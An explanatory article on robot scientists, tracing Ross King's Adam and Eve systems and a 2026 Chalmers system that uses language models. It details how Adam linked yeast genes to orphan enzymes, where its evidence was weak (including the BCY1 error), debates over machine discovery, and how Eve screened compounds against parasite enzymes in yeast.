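# Robot scientists from Adam and Eve to the 2026 Chalmers AI scientist

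## What a robot scientist is

A robot scientist is a laboratory system that forms hypotheses, plans experiments to test them, runs the experiments with robotic equipment, interprets the results, and repeats the cycle. Ross D. King, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge and at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, has led the development of several such systems since the early 2000s. The best known are Adam, which studied the genes of baker's yeast, and Eve, which screened chemical compounds for possible use against malaria and other tropical diseases. On 30 September 2026, Chalmers announced a newer system that also uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

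In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, King gives two reasons for building robot scientists. The practical reason is that some problems need more experiments than the world's scientists can carry out. The more philosophical one is that anyone who tries to build a machine that does science has to spell out, in engineering terms, how a hypothesis is formed and how an abstract idea connects to a physical object in the lab.

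### The four steps

*Genesis* (Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues, 2024), a progress report on a later machine from King's group, defines a robot scientist by four things it does autonomously. The robot forms hypotheses to explain observations, devises experiments to test them, physically runs the experiments, and uses the results to revise how probable each hypothesis is. The cycle then repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because the results of one experiment determine the next hypothesis or experiment.

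An earlier paper, *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010), lists the same steps. It adds that because computers take part at every stage, they can log everything, including the goal, hypothesis, instrument settings and conclusion. Another laboratory can then see why an experiment was run as well as how.

Some critics thought "laboratory assistant" was a more accurate name. Sparkes and colleagues agreed that their machines were not independent workers, but replied that laboratory assistants do not generally form hypotheses or decide how to test them. The definition is also somewhat idealized. King admits in the Scientific American article that Adam's hardware and software often broke down and needed a technician, so "autonomous" has always described the reasoning better than the machinery.

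### One cycle in yeast

The following example requires some basic biology. A gene is a stretch of DNA, and many genes carry the instructions for making a protein. Some proteins are enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions in the cell without being changed themselves. Metabolites are the small molecules that enter and leave these reactions. Together, the cell's reactions make up its metabolism, which supplies energy and building material and removes waste.

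Biologists know that yeast has some enzymes without knowing which genes encode them. These are called locally orphan enzymes, and Adam's job was to find their genes. King's worked example is 2-aminoadipate transaminase, a possible target for antifungal drugs.

The first step is to form a hypothesis. Adam's software looked for the gene in other species and found one in the brown rat. It then searched the yeast genome for genes whose proteins resemble the rat protein, because similar proteins often share an ancestor and may have kept its function. Three yeast genes matched, which gave Adam three hypotheses, each of the form "this gene encodes this enzyme".

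Adam's instruments could not observe this directly, so the second step, planning the experiment, had to turn the hypothesis into a prediction about something they could observe. Adam did this with a computer model of yeast metabolism. If the gene does encode the enzyme, yeast without that gene should respond unusually to food containing a chemical involved in the enzyme's reaction. Testing this requires a deletion strain, which is yeast from which biologists have removed one known gene. Sparkes and colleagues describe a design with four groups: the deletion strain with and without the added chemical, and normal yeast with and without it. All four are necessary because the missing gene might slow growth whatever the food, and the chemical might change the growth of any yeast. The experiment therefore tests whether the two strains respond differently to the chemical.

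Robots carry out the third step. Adam was an enclosed automated laboratory, about the size of a small office cubicle, in which robotic arms moved plastic plates between a freezer, liquid-handling machines, incubators and measuring instruments. Each plate had many small wells, each holding a separate yeast culture. *Representation of research hypotheses*, a paper that describes the equipment, puts Adam's capacity at about 1,000 new experiments and more than 200,000 observations a day. A typical experiment ran for four days.

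The next step is to interpret the raw data, which are measurements of light. A culture turns cloudier as its cells multiply, so an instrument can estimate its density by shining light through the well. Repeated readings, plotted against time, give a growth curve. Software can extract the growth rate from this curve, the delay before growth begins, or the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises in a single number how well the cells grew over the whole period. A culture that starts late or grows slowly has a smaller area.

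The 2026 system makes predictions in these terms. *Knowledge models and inference frameworks for scientific discovery* (Gower, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of its builders, gives the example that yeast growing in 5 millimolar caffeine should have a smaller AUC over 20 hours if the medium also contains 5 millimolar of the amino acid arginine. The hypothesis that caffeine and arginine interact would be too vague for a robot to run as an experiment.

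The growth curves are hard to interpret because biologists had already found the yeast genes whose removal changes growth in an obvious way, so the deletions left for Adam usually made only a slight difference. Telling a slight difference from noise takes many repeats of the same culture and a lot of statistics. The evidence pointed to all three candidate genes for 2-aminoadipate transaminase. In a closed loop, the robot uses a result like this to revise its model of metabolism, then forms its next hypotheses from the revised model.

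### Why yeast

Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, is used to make bread and beer. It suits robots because it is small, cheap to grow and quick to multiply, and because its growth is easy to measure and sensitive to changes in its genes or food. Biologists can alter its genes easily, with fewer ethical and legal complications than in animals. They also have a collection of deletion strains, each missing a particular gene, that covers genes across the genome, so a robot can usually test the effect of losing a gene with an existing strain.

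Scientists fully sequenced the yeast genome in 1996, the first for any eukaryote, and researchers have since put much of what they know about its roughly 6,000 genes into shared databases. Unlike a person, who can learn from a textbook, Adam needed its background knowledge as explicit, machine-readable facts, and these existed for yeast. There is still plenty to discover, though. Tiukova and colleagues estimate that about 20% of yeast proteins remain largely unannotated, meaning that little has been recorded about what they do.

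The larger reason is that yeast cells resemble ours. Both are eukaryotic, meaning they keep their DNA inside a nucleus, as the cells of all animals and plants do. The last common ancestor of yeast and humans lived around a billion years ago, but evolution has conserved much of the cells' basic machinery. King's long-term plan is to understand yeast first, then human cells, then organs and finally whole people. A finding in yeast suggests what may be true in human cells, but someone still has to test it there.

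### Neighbouring kinds of machine

Most laboratory automation carries out instructions. In high-throughput screening, robots run very many similar tests, such as trying every compound in a chemical library against one target. People set up the sequence beforehand and analyse the results afterwards. Tiukova and colleagues point out that no single test in such a run is meant to test a hypothesis about a model. The same applies to biofoundries and cloud laboratories, automated facilities that run experiments to a customer's order. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology*, a review of laboratory methods, observes that Adam physically resembled a biofoundry. The main difference was that Adam generated the hypotheses it tested.

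Self-driving laboratories come closer to being robot scientists because their software chooses each experiment based on earlier results, often to improve a product or a process. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the field, describes a 2021 system that tuned the conditions of an enzyme test. A company's control software, connected remotely to robots in a government laboratory, used Bayesian optimisation, which keeps a statistical estimate of how the conditions affect the outcome and uses it to pick the next trials. The system needed to try only 7% of the possible combinations. This kind of work produces a good set of conditions but may not explain why they are good.

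Eve is a borderline case. In 2010 its builders called it a robot scientist and planned for it to form hypotheses about which compounds would be active against a disease target. King has since said, in an interview for Robohub's *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), that Eve "optimises a process, rather than doing pure science". In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a survey of the field, he classes it as a pioneering self-driving laboratory. Both descriptions are defensible, because "This compound will kill the parasite" is a testable hypothesis but a much less substantial one than a claim about what a gene does.

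The third related kind of system is software that proposes ideas but runs no laboratory experiments. *Kosmos* (2025) describes one such system, which it calls an "AI scientist". A user supplies a research objective and a dataset, and for up to 12 hours the software alternates between analysing the data, searching the literature and generating hypotheses. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. It then produces a report, and someone else has to carry out any new experiments the report suggests.

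Software like this usually relies on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. This lets it answer questions, write code and draft plans. According to *AI for Biologists* (2026), the plain chat versions sometimes produce fluent but false statements and cannot run software themselves. It also describes "agentic" systems, which connect a model to outside tools.

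The terminology is inconsistent. Tiukova and colleagues list "robot scientist", "AI scientist" and "self-driving lab" as synonyms. Two years later King separated the last two, but his definition of an AI scientist allows experiments that are "physical or computational", so it includes systems that do no laboratory work. The Chalmers announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), calls the new system both an AI scientist and an advance in self-driving laboratories. "Robot scientist" is the most precise of the three terms because it requires both a hypothesis and a physical experiment.

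### Timeline

Two famous precursors analyzed data but ran no experiments. DENDRAL worked out chemical structures from laboratory measurements in the 1960s, and BACON later rediscovered forms of known scientific laws from numerical data. King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with being the first to use an AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 1990s | King has the idea of automating research in his first academic post, at the University of Wales, Aberystwyth |
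| 2004 | King and colleagues describe a prototype in *Nature* |
| End of 2005 | The Aberystwyth team commissions Adam |
| 2009 | The team commissions Eve early in the year; *Science* publishes Adam's results |
| 2015 | The group reports Eve's work on drug screening |
| 2024 | The group describes Genesis, a machine for improving models of the yeast cell, with 12 of a planned 1,000 miniature culture vessels working |
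| 2025 | A preprint describes the system with language models |
| 12 January 2026 | The *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* receives the paper |
| 15 May 2026 | The journal accepts it |
| 30 September 2026 | Chalmers announces the system |
| October 2026 | News outlets report it widely |

The 2004 prototype and Adam are easy to confuse, partly because later papers cite the *Nature* article when they discuss Adam. King told Robohub that the 2004 work automated the steps of the method one at a time. People still had to link them into a cycle, and the system found nothing new. According to Sparkes and colleagues, the early software started from an incomplete model of how yeast makes one family of amino acids and filled the gaps with known links between genes and enzymes. This was a sensible test because the researchers could check the answers. Adam's 2009 results were the group's first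 claim to new knowledge.

The work on the 2026 system is older than the headlines about it. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues describe the system in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026), and they downloaded the yeast databases for the work in December 2024. The journal gives the paper's acceptance date as 15 May, though Gower gives it as 8 May. The finished article was online by 21 August, more than five weeks before the university's announcement.

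Brunnsåker and colleagues write in the paper that the workflow "is not fully automated". Within days, on 1 October, the Swedish trade publication Evertiq ran the headline *Chalmers AI-robot kan forska helt själv* (2026), which means that the robot can do research entirely by itself. Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an ‘AI scientist’* (2026), published a day later, used the weaker phrase "minimal human input" in its summary.

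## How Adam linked genes to enzymes, and whether it made discoveries

The claim that Adam produced new knowledge depends on a long chain of inference, from a gap in a computer model of yeast to small differences in how cloudy some yeast cultures became. Readers can check most of the steps, because King's group published the rules Adam's software followed, the measurements, and a record of every hypothesis.

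### Finding a gap and proposing a gene

Adam's background knowledge was a model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites. It was written in Prolog, a programming language built from logical facts and rules. *Representation of research hypotheses* describes the model as a network in which metabolites are points and enzymes are the arrows between them. If the software can trace a path from the nutrients in the growth medium to every compound the cell needs, it predicts that the cell will grow. To predict the effect of losing an enzyme, it removes that enzyme's arrow and looks for another route. According to the *Supporting Online Material* for the group's 2009 paper, the model was as good as the leading alternative method at predicting which gene deletions kill the cell.

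The team included some reactions in Adam's model because biochemists had evidence that these reactions take place in yeast, even though Adam's database listed no yeast gene for their enzymes. The team took most of that database from KEGG, a public collection of genes and reactions, and froze its contents in October 2006.

These are locally orphan enzymes. Pouliot and Karp (2007), in *A Survey of Orphan Enzyme Activities*, use "orphan" more strictly, for an enzyme with no known gene sequence in any organism. Their earlier database searches had found no sequence for at least 36% of officially classified enzyme activities. Adam could not link those activities to genes, because its method starts from a gene already identified in another species.

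The procedure has six steps:

1. Find every reaction in the model whose enzyme has no gene.
2. Work out which of these reactions the cell needs for normal growth, by removing each one and checking whether a path remains.
3. Look up the enzyme's EC number, a four-part code that classifies enzymes by the reaction they speed up.
4. Collect the genes that encode enzymes with the same EC number in other organisms.
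5. Search the yeast genome for genes whose proteins have similar sequences.
6. Propose that each good match encodes the missing enzyme.

The proposal at the end is an example of abduction, which means inferring a fact that, if true, would explain what is already known. Sparkes and colleagues distinguish it from deduction, which draws valid facts from known facts and rules, and from induction, which infers general rules from facts. Here, the known fact is that a yeast protein resembles a protein from another species, such as a rat. One explanation is that both descend from the same ancestral gene and have kept its function. But the proteins could still look alike if one of them had changed its function, so hypotheses produced by abduction have to be tested.

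King's group first used a purely logical program to form hypotheses, but it was too slow for a model of the whole metabolism. The sequence search that replaced it is a standard tool. Biologists routinely label the genes in a new genome by looking for similar genes elsewhere, and the *Supporting Online Material* describes this labelling as a vast exercise in abduction. That is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that ordinary software already produced hypotheses of this kind in great numbers. Adam was unusual because it also tested its hypotheses.

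### Turning a hypothesis about YER152C into an experiment

The clearest example is the gene YER152C. A yeast gene's name gives its location. Y stands for yeast, E for the fifth chromosome, R for its right arm, 152 for the gene's place along that arm, and C for one of the two strands of DNA. In 2009, YER152C had no known function.

The orphan enzyme was 2-aminoadipate transaminase (EC 2.6.1.39), which moves an amino group, a small fragment containing nitrogen, from one molecule to another. Yeast uses it to make the amino acid lysine. *Comparative Analyses of Homocitrate Synthase Genes of Ascomycetous Yeasts* explains that fungi make lysine by way of 2-aminoadipate, while animals cannot make lysine at all. A drug that blocked the fungal enzyme might therefore leave the patient unharmed. Biochemists had studied the enzyme since the 1950s and found in the 1960s that yeast has at least two forms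 of it.

Adam started with the brown rat's gene for this enzyme, the only such gene in its database. Three yeast genes matched it, listed here in order of similarity: YER152C, YJL060W (also called BNA3) and YGL202W (also called ARO8). Adam's software stored the first hypothesis as a line of Prolog, `encodes(yer152c,ec.2.6.1.39)`, together with its negation.

The robot could not act on that line because its stores contained only yeast strains and chemicals. The software therefore searched the model for metabolites within two reactions of the enzyme and compared them with the chemicals in stock. Three were available: lysine, 2-aminoadipate and saccharopine, an intermediate between the other two. All three come after the missing step on the way to lysine, so supplying them should help a cell that has trouble with that step. This gave three narrower hypotheses, one for each nutrient, that it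 would affect the strain without YER152C differently from normal yeast.

A standard plate has 96 wells, which allowed 24 repeats of each of the four combinations of strain and nutrient. Conditions can vary across a plate, so the software arranged the cultures in six Latin squares. In a Latin square, each combination appears once in every row and column, so a warm corner, for example, does not favour one combination. The *Supporting Online Material* calls such layouts impractical to set up by hand.

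Adam then took the strains from a freezer at −20°C and grew them in a rich medium. Next it moved a fixed quantity of cells from each culture into a plainer medium of known composition, with or without the extra nutrient. The machine had three robot arms, three incubators at 30°C, two plate readers and three liquid handlers, one of which could handle all 96 wells at once. Seven cameras and 20 sensors recorded the surroundings. The readers measured each culture at least every half hour. For one well in the YER152C study, the public record lists 51 readings from the preliminary growth and 298 from the test.

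The software reduced each well's growth curve to a few numbers, such as the maximum growth rate. It then used decision trees, which learn a series of yes-or-no questions from examples, to predict from these numbers whether a response to the nutrient came from the deletion strain or from normal yeast. If the two strains respond alike, its accuracy should be no better than chance. For YER152C, it was right 74% of the time with the most informative nutrient. To estimate how often chance alone would produce this accuracy, the software shuffled the strain labels and repeated the classification many times. The shuffled data were classified at least as accurately in about 3.3% of trials, a P value of 0.033.

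In the worked example in *Representation of research hypotheses*, lysine affected the deletion strain differently, but another nutrient did not. Under the rules, the software can confirm the general hypothesis if two of the three narrower ones hold. Adam's results were consistent with all three candidate genes.

### Checking the enzyme by hand

A change in growth is indirect evidence about an enzyme, so members of the team tested the proteins directly. They purified the proteins made from YER152C, BNA3 and ARO8 and mixed each with 2-aminoadipate. If the protein works, the reaction produces glutamate. In their protocol, *Protein expression*, a second enzyme breaks down the glutamate and produces NADPH, which absorbs ultraviolet light, and an instrument measures the rise in absorption. As controls, the team also ran the test with no protein and with the protein of an unrelated gene, SFA1. All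 three candidates carried out the reaction.

This is much stronger evidence than the growth curves, although it shows only what a protein can do in a test tube. Transaminases often accept several starting molecules, and a living cell may use these enzymes mainly for something else.

The team therefore also built strains lacking two of the three genes. If two genes back each other up, losing both should do more damage than losing either one. Yeast lacking both ARO8 and YER152C responded more abnormally to the nutrients than yeast lacking only one of them. Deleting BNA3 and YER152C together had much the same effect as deleting BNA3 alone. The team reported that deleting ARO8 and BNA3 together was lethal, but this is not true under all conditions. Ohashi, Chaleckis and colleagues (2017) grew a strain that lacked both genes, as well as YER152C and ARO9 (*Kynurenine aminotransferase activity of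 Aro8/Aro9 engage tryptophan degradation by producing kynurenic acid*). Their medium contained lysine, which may explain the difference.

The team's *Summary of Evidence About the Genes Encoding the Orphan Enzyme 2A2OA* (2A2OA is an abbreviation for the same enzyme) assesses the evidence for each gene separately. Part of that evidence is protein weight. In 1969 biochemists estimated that one form of the enzyme weighed about 100 kilodaltons, a unit of protein mass. The BNA3 and YER152C proteins weigh about 50 each, so two copies of either would fit. The estimate for the other form was about 140, which poorly matches ARO8's protein at 56, and the team could only suggest a measurement error or some later modification of the protein. It concluded that BNA3 and YER152C encode the lighter form and ARO8 the heavier one, and it rated the evidence for YER152C as generally the weakest. The *Supporting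 Online Material* accordingly says that YER152C "probably" encodes the enzyme.

### Twenty hypotheses and twelve confirmations

The full study tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Adam made 6,657,024 measurements of cell density, which formed 26,495 growth curves. The team reported that 12 hypotheses with no previous evidence had passed the usual statistical threshold, a P value below 0.05.

In the published results, 18 of Adam's 20 hypotheses had P values below 0.05. For five of the 18, people searching the literature found that other biologists already had good evidence for the gene's role. One more, about the gene BCY1, was probably wrong, which leaves 12.

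| Outcome | Number | Genes |
|---|---|---|
| New, P below 0.0025 | 8 | SOL1, SOL3, SOL4, SFA1, THI22, GTT2, YNR073C, YJL218W |
| New, P between 0.0025 and 0.05 | 4 | XYL2, BNA3, YNR027W, YER152C |
| Earlier evidence, P below 0.05 | 5 | PNP1, ARO8, FAU1, SLC1, FMS1 |
| Probable error, P below 0.05 | 1 | BCY1 |
| P above 0.05 | 2 | MEU1, YJL045W |

There was also earlier evidence for MEU1, making six such genes. Adam's hypothesis about MEU1 was correct, but the growth experiments did not support it strongly enough, so the team called this case arguably an error of omission.

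The six genes with earlier evidence were an accidental test of the method. Adam's software had treated their enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete, and the experiments gave the right answer for five of the six. These genes account for five of the 13 enzymes, which shows how often an "orphan" is a gap in record-keeping. Shearer, Altman and Rhee (2014) also found such gaps when they searched the literature, databases and patents for the sequences of supposed orphan enzymes. They found sequences for 275, a quarter of the total.

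Of the 12 new confirmations, only BNA3 and YER152C also had direct tests with purified protein. The other ten depend on sequence similarity and growth curves. The protein tests also included ARO8, but it is not among the 12 because biochemists had shown in 1998 that its protein could carry out the reaction. SFA1 was included only as a comparison, and nobody tested its protein for the function Adam had proposed.

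Later accounts by the same group count the checks differently. Sparkes and colleagues say the literature search supported six more of the 12 conclusions, but the original results place those six genes outside the 12. King's article in Scientific American counts seven conclusions as already known, one as wrong and 12 as new. None of these categories fits YJL045W, which had no earlier evidence and did not pass the threshold.

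If 20 hypotheses are all false, about one should still pass a test at 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025. The team's paper does not include this correction, so the following figures are a new calculation from its published P values. Eight of the 12 new hypotheses pass the stricter threshold. The four that fail include BNA3 and YER152C, the only two with direct evidence from purified protein. All 12 pass the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the accepted results.

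Even the corrected figures may be somewhat too favorable. For each gene, the published accuracy is the highest found with any nutrient, and the team tried as many as 11 nutrients on a single gene. Picking the best of several makes a lucky result more likely, unless the shuffled trials also used the best of several nutrients. Still, 18 passes out of 20 is far more than luck would produce, and most of these deletion strains probably did respond unusually to the nutrients.

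Whether they did so for the reason Adam's software proposed is less certain. Biologists had already established a different function for six of the 12 genes by direct experiment. The team did not count this as a contradiction unless the known function could explain the growth results. For example, biologists had identified SOL3 and SOL4 as genes for another enzyme. The team replied that the two reactions are chemically similar and that the earlier whole-cell experiments might not have told them apart. For GTT2, it pointed out that a related human protein is known to have both functions. These are reasonable arguments that the hypotheses could be true, but testing the purified proteins would have been more convincing.

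The same overlap between functions may explain why biologists had missed these genes. Fourteen of the 20 have a similar copy elsewhere in the yeast genome. When one copy is missing, another may partly replace it, so the cell grows almost normally and researchers looking for an obvious defect find none. Adam's 24 repeats and careful plate layouts were useful for detecting such small differences in growth.

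### The mistake about BCY1

Adam's software proposed that the gene BCY1 encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. The experiments seemed to support this very strongly. All 11 nutrients the model picked out affected yeast without BCY1 differently from normal yeast. The software could tell the two strains apart with 92% accuracy, the second-highest figure in the study, and the P value was below 0.0001.

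Biologists already knew that BCY1 instead encodes a protein that helps control a kinase, an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off by attaching a phosphate group to them. Losing this control can disturb many parts of metabolism at once, which would be enough to explain why the strain reacted to so many nutrients. Adam's software could not generate this explanation because its model contained metabolic reactions but nothing that regulates them.

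The team did not rule out that BCY1 does both jobs, and noted that yeast with a faulty BCY1 is known to be sensitive to a shortage of ammonium, which glutaminase produces. But BCY1's known function makes the glutaminase hypothesis unnecessary. The statistics correctly showed that the strain grew differently. The mistake was in inferring the cause, and more repeats of the experiment would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. People found the problem by reading the literature.

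The same thing could have happened with any of the ten new claims that nobody tested directly. A gene can affect growth on a nutrient in many ways without encoding the enzyme next to that nutrient in the model.

### What later work says about the three genes

Databases now list YER152C with the function that Adam's software proposed. Ensembl, a genome browser, gives the description "Protein with 2-aminoadipate transaminase activity", which it takes from the Saccharomyces Genome Database, the main reference for yeast genes. The gene record at NCBI, the US government's biotechnology information centre, gives the enzyme's name as the protein's name.

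This shows that curators accept the claim, but it is not a second test of it, because curators write such descriptions from published papers, and this one may well come from the team's own experiments. BioGRID's *YER152C* also lists only one molecular function for the protein, meaning a reaction it can carry out, and no biological process, which leaves open whether the cell uses it to make lysine.

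The evidence for ARO8 is stronger. KEGG's entry *YGL202W* lists its protein as a transaminase for both 2-aminoadipate and a group of other amino acids, and places it in the pathway for making lysine. *Evolutionary origin and functional diversification of aminotransferases*, a review of this enzyme family, also reports that ARO8 has a role in making lysine. But ARO8 is the gene that already had evidence before Adam.

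The same review reports that the protein of a fourth gene, ARO9, can also act on 2-aminoadipate. ARO9 was not among Adam's three candidates. Ohashi and colleagues ran a similar search of the yeast genome, starting from the human version of the enzyme, and found six genes, including ARO9 and all three of Adam's. Adam's list may therefore have been incomplete as well as partly unproven.

Ohashi and colleagues also independently tested BNA3, but for a different reaction. When Adam's results came out, researchers had recently shown that BNA3's protein can convert kynurenine, a breakdown product of the amino acid tryptophan, into kynurenic acid. King's group took this as support, because enzymes that act on kynurenine often act on 2-aminoadipate too. Ohashi and colleagues deleted the candidate genes and measured how much kynurenic acid the cells contained. Deleting ARO9 reduced the level to 22%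 of normal, and deleting both ARO8 and ARO9 reduced it to 4%. Deleting BNA3 and YER152C as well made no further difference in their preliminary data.

So BNA3 is not a major source of kynurenic acid in living yeast, even if its protein can make it in a test tube. This weakens the supporting argument from kynurenine. It is not direct evidence against Adam's hypothesis, because Ohashi and colleagues did not measure 2-aminoadipate, and BNA3's main function could be the one Adam's software proposed. A direct test would be to remove the genes in different combinations and see which strains can still make their own lysine.

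Other researchers did not treat the puzzle as solved. A 2012 paper, *Comparative Analyses of Homocitrate Synthase Genes of Ascomycetous Yeasts*, names the genes for every enzyme in the yeast lysine pathway except this one. A 2023 review, *Interconnected Set of Enzymes Provide Lysine Biosynthetic Intermediates and Ornithine Derivatives*, still calls the fungal enzyme "poorly known" and counts two versions of it in baker's yeast, whereas King's group had proposed three genes. Two years after the results came out, King wrote in Scientific American that as far as he knew nobody outside his group had tried to reproduce them.

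### Whether a machine can discover

King's group gave the robot a name that reflected the claim that it made discoveries. Yong (2009), in *Enter Adam, the Robot Scientist*, reports that "Adam" is almost an acronym for "A Discovery Machine" and also refers to the economist Adam Smith and the biblical Adam. Critics objected that Adam's findings were not really new, were not really Adam's, and were too minor to show much about science.

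The objection that machines cannot produce anything new dates back to the 19th century, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In Adam's case, the argument is that the answers were already implicit in the model and databases that people had supplied. The team accepted that the new knowledge was modest but said it was not trivial, because it shed light on a 50-year-old puzzle. King also borrowed a reply from Alan Turing, who compared machines to pupils, whose teachers do not get all the credit for what they discover.

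Turing's reply is about who deserves the credit, which is slightly different from whether the answer was already there. On the second question, Lovelace's objection is strong against Adam's hypotheses, because the three candidates followed from a routine search once the database contained the rat gene and the yeast genome. It is much weaker against the results. Nothing in the database determined how yeast without YER152C would grow with added lysine, and two of the 20 hypotheses failed the test. The experiments added information that the programmers did not have, so in this sense Adam produced something new, even though people had specified in advance every kind of answer it could give.

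Whether the work was Adam's own is the point of the "laboratory assistant" objection. The 2009 paper claims only that, once people have built the system, it needs no further intellectual help to run cycles of simple experiments. To show the cycle repeating, the team had Adam redo the 2004 prototype's problem, whose answers were already known, and it did slightly better than the prototype. (It still needed technicians.)

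But people did much of the intellectual work before and after those cycles. They chose the problem, built the model and corrected it by hand where they noticed conflicts. After the experiments they searched the literature, caught the probable mistake about BCY1 and tested the three proteins. For YER152C, the machine supplied the hypothesis and the first evidence, and people supplied the evidence that made it credible. The team's web page, *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"*, divides the credit similarly. Its list of contributions credits ADAM with "automated experimentation" and people, identified by their initials, with the rest, but all 13 of the paper's authors are people.

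A related complaint is that a robot cannot make a lucky discovery because it looks only for what its programmers told it to look for. Sparkes and colleagues answered that most such discoveries come from experiments whose designers had not thought through every possible outcome, and that richer models would bring robots closer to innovative thought. Adam's data did contain one surprise, which emerged when the team, not the robot, decided to reuse the measurements to compare growth rates. Most deletion strains had a slightly higher maximum growth rate than normal yeast, which casts doubt on the common assumption that yeast has evolved to grow as fast as possible.

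The sharpest criticism came from two physicists, the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams. In June 2009 they wrote a letter to *Science* about Adam and a Cornell University program that had worked out laws of motion from recordings of moving objects such as pendulums. They used the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's distinction between "normal" science, in which researchers solve problems within an accepted framework, and scientific revolutions, in which they replace the framework. In the central sentence of their argument, quoted in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, the physicists saw "no mechanism" that would let machines start a revolution, whatever machines might add to normal science.

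King's group replied in August with *Make way for robot scientists* (Byrne, Liakata and colleagues, 2009). They agreed that nobody could yet automate revolutionary science, but objected to the physicists' claim that normal science adds little to knowledge, since it would dismiss nearly everything scientists do. They also argued that failing to imagine a mechanism does not prove that there is none. Chess programs, they noted, had improved gradually with better hardware and software until they played at world-championship level. The group suggested that scientific ability might form a similar continuum, from Adam through most human scientists up to Darwin and Newton. They added that the physicists had ignored the possibility that people and machines could together make a revolution that neither could make alone.

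The reply on normal science is convincing. Many biologists are paid to find the genes for enzymes, and nobody denies that they make discoveries. The chess comparison is weaker, because the rules and pieces of chess never change, whereas a scientific revolution changes the kinds of things a theory contains. King himself noted in Scientific American that chess is a bounded, abstract world and that science would be harder to automate, though his reason was that experiments take place in the physical world.

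Whether a machine could produce a scientific revolution depends largely on whether a revolution is ordinary discovery on a larger scale. Patrick Langley, who worked on the early discovery program BACON, told Communications of the ACM that discovery can be seen as a search through a space of laws and models. On that view, a revolution is a search through a bigger space, and better computers should eventually manage it. Abrahams said in the same article that nothing since 2009 had changed his mind. King conceded that Adam stored more facts than any human knows but lacked the deep understanding of biology that he thought a scientist needs "to actually manipulate concepts in novel ways".

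BCY1 is a small example of what he meant. Every hypothesis in Adam's search paired a yeast gene with an enzyme from the model, but the better explanation involved a regulator, which the model could not represent. This limit came from Adam's design and does not show that every machine must share it. Adding regulators to the model would have let the software consider the right answer, but it was people who noticed that they were missing.

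## How Eve tested drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases

Adam's growth experiments could show that a yeast strain was unusual but not why, which led to the mistake about BCY1. Eve, the group's drug-screening machine, also measured yeast growth, but its builders made causes easier to identify by comparing strains that differed only in one enzyme and a coloured marker. If a compound slows one strain but not another, the enzyme is the most likely reason.

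### Why the team chose neglected diseases

Mosquitoes spread the single-celled parasites that cause malaria. The World Health Organization estimates 282 million cases in 2024, nine million more than the year before, according to allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026). Eve's other main targets were Chagas disease, African sleeping sickness, leishmaniasis and schistosomiasis, which are also caused by parasites and mostly affect people in poor countries. A new drug usually costs more than $1 billion and takes more than ten years to develop, so companies have had little reason to work on these diseases.

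*Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015), the main paper on Eve, gives three reasons for choosing these diseases: they do enormous harm, there is little competition from the much richer pharmaceutical industry, and a treatment has a clear goal, which is to kill the parasite. For many other diseases, researchers do not know what a drug should act on. People have to turn the goal into a measurement before a robot can start, so the goal must be well defined.

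The paper says these diseases kill millions of people a year, which seems too high. Two years earlier, the group had put deaths from malaria at over half a million, and deaths from the other four diseases combined at about the same.

A new kind of test might also solve a practical problem in finding drugs against *Plasmodium vivax*, the most widespread malaria parasite. It usually causes milder illness than *Plasmodium falciparum*, but it can lie dormant in the liver for weeks or years and then make the patient ill again. Laboratories cannot keep it growing outside an animal, so researchers cannot test thousands of compounds by simply adding them to cultures of the parasite.

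*Yeast-based automated high-throughput screens to identify anti-parasitic lead compounds* (Bilsland, Sparkes and colleagues, 2013) compares the two usual ways of testing compounds. Tests on whole parasites show whether a compound kills them, but not how it does so or whether it is also poisonous to people. Tests on a purified parasite protein show whether a compound acts on it, but not whether the compound can get into a living cell. Eve's test falls between the two because it uses a parasite's protein inside living yeast.

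### How the yeast test works

Most of the work used dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that cells need to make components of DNA. Malaria parasites, yeast and humans each have their own version. The malaria drug pyrimethamine blocks the parasite's version, but many parasites now have altered forms that the drug does not block well.

The test has six steps:

1. Researchers delete yeast's own DHFR gene and give the cells a replacement from a parasite, a drug-resistant parasite or a human. The yeast can then grow only if the replacement enzyme works.
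2. They make the yeast easier to poison. They remove a protein that pumps many drugs out of the cell, and add a chemical that reduces the amount of the replacement enzyme. In a pilot test, this chemical made yeast with the *P. falciparum* enzyme at least 50 times more sensitive to pyrimethamine.
3. They give each strain a gene for a different fluorescent protein, so that one strain glows red, another yellow and another blue.
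4. They mix three strains, one of them with the human enzyme. Eve puts the mixture into plates with 384 wells, and each well also receives one compound.
5. Every 90 minutes, Eve moves the plates from an incubator to an instrument that measures each colour separately. This gives three growth curves for every well.
6. Software looks for compounds that slow a strain with a parasite enzyme much more than the strain with the human one.

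Earlier researchers had shown that yeast could survive with human or *Plasmodium* DHFR in place of its own. In *Functional Expression of Parasite Drug Targets and Their Human Orthologs in Yeast*, Bilsland, Pir and colleagues (2011) extended this approach to several other parasites and tested whether the strains responded differently to pyrimethamine.

Growing the strains together has two advantages. They share a temperature, food supply and dose, so differences between wells matter much less than they did for Adam. They also compete for food, which makes a small difference in growth rate larger by the end of the experiment.

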